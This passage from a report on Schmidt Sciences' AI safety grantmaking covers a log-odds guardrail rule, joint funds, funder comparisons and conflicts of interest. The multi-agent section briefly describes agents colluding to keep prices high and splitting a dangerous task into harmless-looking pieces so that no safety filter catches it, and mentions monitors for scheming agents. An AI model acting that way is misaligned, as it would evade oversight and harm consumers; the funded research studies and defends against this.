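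*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a more precise rule for a system that answers questions. The designers first choose an event that counts as harm. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of that event if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if answering would raise them by a threshold α or more. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

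For example, suppose harm has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 2% chance if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would withhold the answer, but one that blocked only risks above 5% would allow it. If the situation is already dangerous, with a 30% chance of harm whether or not the system answers, the 5% limit blocks the answer, while the log-odds rule allows it because answering adds no risk.

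Both rules depend on good estimates. If the guardrail underestimates the harm an answer could do, it will let the answer through, so the 2026 paper recommends a cautious threshold.

The grant's contribution to this progress is unclear. Schmidt Sciences confirms that it has supported Bengio's safety research, but the 2025 paper appeared in the same month as the first awards, so the basic idea probably came before the money. Bengio's project might have trouble qualifying under the 2026 rules, because Schmidt Sciences now excludes "model safeguards", such as input and output filters. A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers is arguably such a filter.

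## Joint funds, share of AI safety funding and questions of independence

Schmidt Sciences also pays into joint funds with governments, AI companies and other donors. Three of these are for AI safety. The partners have published a total for each one, but not how much Schmidt Sciences contributed.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. In late 2023 they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences among the donors, along with two other foundations and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences didn't exist until January 2024, so either the Schmidts made the original pledge under another name or their organisation joined later.

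In 2025 the fund announced 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 applicants, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or hide their real aims. SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The 2024 draft agenda for Schmidt Sciences' own safety programme excluded this kind of research, so the joint fund let Schmidt Sciences support work that its own grants did not cover.

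The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so a body that the four companies founded now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their models. This may soon matter less, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a grantmaking platform, found no new grantees in 2026 and concludes that the fund is probably winding down.

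### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, leads the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences joined at the launch in July 2025, when the partners planned to direct up to $20 million to research, in grants of up to $1.3 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were to supply computing.

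By February 2026 more partners had joined and the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Schmidt Sciences as a backer but does not give its share.

UK AISI ran the selection. It received more than 800 applications and invited 101 applicants to write full proposals, and its staff helped them with plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 projects won funding, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about one application in thirteen. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was £450,000.

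The project includes research outside computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should be made to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who is also an AI2050 fellow, are testing a training method with more predictable results. If it works, developers could steer a model away from simple but misaligned solutions.

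The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow.

### The multi-agent safety call

Schmidt Sciences has a larger role in the joint call on multi-agent safety, because it manages the operations. Its partners are Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a research charity) and ARIA (a British government agency that funds ambitious research), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call on 11 June, with up to $10 million for researchers worldwide.

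Most safety tests examine one model at a time. But agents that each pass such a test could still cause harm together. Pricing agents from rival shops, for instance, might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four areas of research:

- Sandboxes and testbeds would let researchers watch many agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and money. Researchers also need to know when results from a simulation would hold outside it.
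- The science of agent networks asks how a group acquires abilities or aims that no member has alone. Agents might, for example, split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no single agent's safety filter catches it.
- Work on agent infrastructure would test and strengthen the systems that agents use to identify each other, build reputations and make binding commitments. Methods designed for people may fail here, since an agent with a bad reputation can be copied and start again.
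- Oversight and control covers ways to detect collusion, trace a failure back to the agents responsible and slow a network down before a problem spreads.

The call excludes the safety of single agents and any solution in which one party controls all the agents. It also excludes simple games with no credible link to real deployments, and work that mainly makes agents more capable.

Researchers could apply for grants of either up to $300,000 or $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The full $10 million would pay for only ten grants at the upper limit. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but Manifund had found no announced awards by 1 November.

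### Schmidt Sciences among other funders

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

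The other figures in the table, except those for the Alignment Project, come from Manifund. The Schmidt Sciences figures cover its own safety programme, and the 2026 figure is an estimate.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Typical recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Research organisations, new institutes, training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | $63.1 million (main round) | Nonprofits, including advocates of limits on AI |
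| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | University laboratories and research nonprofits |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $0.7 million recorded | Individuals and small new projects |
| Alignment Project (government-led) | – | £27 million | Researchers in many disciplines |

Manifund's full list of funders adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Schmidt Sciences' share falls from 1.8% to about 1.1%, even though its giving is expected to double. These shares are rough because Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The totals also leave out most government spending and AI companies' own research.

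Coefficient Giving's greater scale lets it make much larger grants. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, sixteen times the total of Schmidt Sciences' first round. Coefficient Giving usually looks for grantees itself and helps them expand, while Schmidt Sciences asks researchers, most of whom stay in their university jobs, to compete for funding on set scientific questions. Schmidt Sciences probably matters more to academics than its 1% or 2% share suggests.

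The Survival and Flourishing Fund differs more in purpose. Tallinn, its main donor, wants to support speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI as well as research, whereas Schmidt Sciences' safety programme excludes policy and governance. About 86% of the fund's 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5 million to $6 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its managers decided to close it in August 2026, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF*. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

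Governments run smaller programmes too. UK AISI awarded about £4 million to 20 projects on how AI affects systems such as healthcare and energy (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million on subjects that overlap heavily with Schmidt Sciences' agenda.

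Funders also support many of the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. Having several funders gives FAR.AI some protection if one withdraws, but it makes the results of any single grant harder to identify.

### Safety as a share of the Fund's giving

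The calculation below compares the safety grants that Schmidt Sciences announced in 2025 and 2026 with the 2024 giving of its parent foundation, the Fund, which Grantable puts at $244.1 million and Granted AI at $228.7 million.

The low estimate includes only the safety programme's own grants and values each inference-time project at $300,000, the amount of the only award whose size is public. The high estimate values each project at the $500,000 limit, adds a quarter of the AI2050 money for these years, and treats the multi-agent call as if Schmidt Sciences were paying for all of it.

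| Millions of dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| First safety round | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| About 20 inference-time projects | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| AI2050 safety fellows | – | 8.5 |
| Multi-agent call | – | 10.0 |
| Two-year total | 16.0 | 38.5 |
| Average per year | 8.0 | 19.3 |
| The Fund's giving in 2024 | 244.1 | 228.7 |
| **Share** | **3.3%** | **8.4%** |

Multi-year awards distort these shares. A three-year fellowship counts in full when Schmidt Sciences announces it, but the Fund would pay only about a third of it each year. Announced sums therefore exceed payments while a programme is growing. Sums announced as "up to" a given amount also push the estimates upward. The high estimate is certainly too high for the multi-agent call, because that call has other funders.

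Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. The Fund's giving grew by about 25% in 2024, and if it grew as fast again in 2025, the low estimate would fall to 2.6%. But neither column includes Schmidt Sciences' payments to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, or awards from its other 2026 calls. If the safety programme gives $20 million in 2026, as Manifund estimates, that alone would equal 8.2% of the Fund's 2024 giving.

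### Eric Schmidt's investments and views

Schmidt has a financial interest in how AI develops. The family's investment office, Hillspire, has invested in more than 22 AI companies since 2019. Schmidt also chairs SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum computing company that began inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Schmidt has invested in several makers of military technology, including the drone company White Stork, and in 2019 still held Alphabet shares worth over $5.3 billion.

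Schmidt has also argued for years that the United States must stay ahead of China in technology. Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI and security from 2019 to 2021, and in 2022 co-wrote the article "America Could Lose the Tech Contest With China". A funder with these interests and views might prefer research that makes AI easier to sell or deploy over research that gives reasons to slow down.

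The grants give this worry limited support. Bengio and Russell, who have both warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, have received Schmidt money. The safety programme now accepts research on catastrophic risk and rejects work close to commercial use, and the multi-agent call is meant for problems that companies would not otherwise solve. Schmidt himself does not always favour speed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang opposed a crash American programme to build superintelligence, partly because rivals might sabotage it.

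Influence would be easier to see in the subjects Schmidt Sciences funds than in individual awards. It funds technical work that could make advanced AI safer, but its safety programme doesn't fund proposals to restrict AI. Manifund describes Schmidt Sciences' wider AI portfolio as more focused on benefits and on accelerating capabilities. These choices are consistent with the worry about Schmidt's interests, but also with the organisation's purpose of funding science, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

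In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. The office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in subjects the office dealt with. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of many organisations that had helped to pay for staff there. The case involved influence on policy, so it is weak evidence about how Schmidt Sciences chooses researchers, but it helps explain why critics look closely at the Schmidts' giving.

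Some other funders have published rules for such conflicts. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that, by default, when it invests in an AI company, it donates all the shares to a malaria charity. The Astralis Foundation, a European funder of AI safety, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Schmidt Sciences doesn't appear to have a comparable public rule about its founders' investments.

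### AI companies and people with several roles

James Manyika, the Google executive who co-chairs AI2050, was to take part in a personal capacity. No award is known to have gone to someone because of a link to Google, but this is hard to check because nominations are closed and outsiders can't see whom the programme passed over.

The multi-agent call, which Google helps fund, criticises new protocols for communication between agents because they tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Its example is A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, so Google's funding didn't keep the company's own technology out of the discussion. The call also prefers strengthening existing systems to replacing them. This preference suits Google, but the call's argument that established systems will be hard to displace is reasonable.

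OpenAI gave researchers in Schmidt Sciences' first round access to its models, which could make them reluctant to publish results that reflect badly on the company. At least one group published such results anyway. In their office-task study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ranked OpenAI's o3-mini worst under their main grading method. This doesn't rule out self-censorship elsewhere, but it is evidence that support from the programme didn't prevent criticism.

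OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant to the Alignment Project does not "influence the existing process" of selection and pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The £5.6 million would cover about twelve projects at the average award. This arrangement gives OpenAI little opportunity to favour particular researchers, though the Alignment Project may be careful not to lose a company that provides a fifth of its money.

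Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, has a grant from Schmidt Sciences and advises the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund. The UK government lists Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but not the OpenAI board seat, which would have been useful for readers to know about. There is no sign that the board seat influenced the Schmidt Sciences grant. Kolter was already a leading researcher on attacks against language models, and such work tends to expose weaknesses in products like OpenAI's.

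Yoshua Bengio's position raises a similar question, though it doesn't involve an AI company. Bengio advises the Alignment Project, whose first 60 grantees included LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. The advisers guide the project's overall direction, while reviewers and the moderation board assess proposals, so Bengio may have had no say in the award. UK AISI's announcement of the grants mentions no steps to separate the two roles.

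Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The 2026 call on trustworthy AI had closed by then, but Schmidt Sciences had not announced any awards. By November, Manifund had found no named successor, and Mark Greaves's staff profile described his leadership of the AI institute in the past tense. Nothing public suggests that Belinsky's move affected the choice of grantees. Understaffing may be the more immediate problem, since Manifund estimates that about two people work on AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, compared with about 75 at Coefficient Giving.
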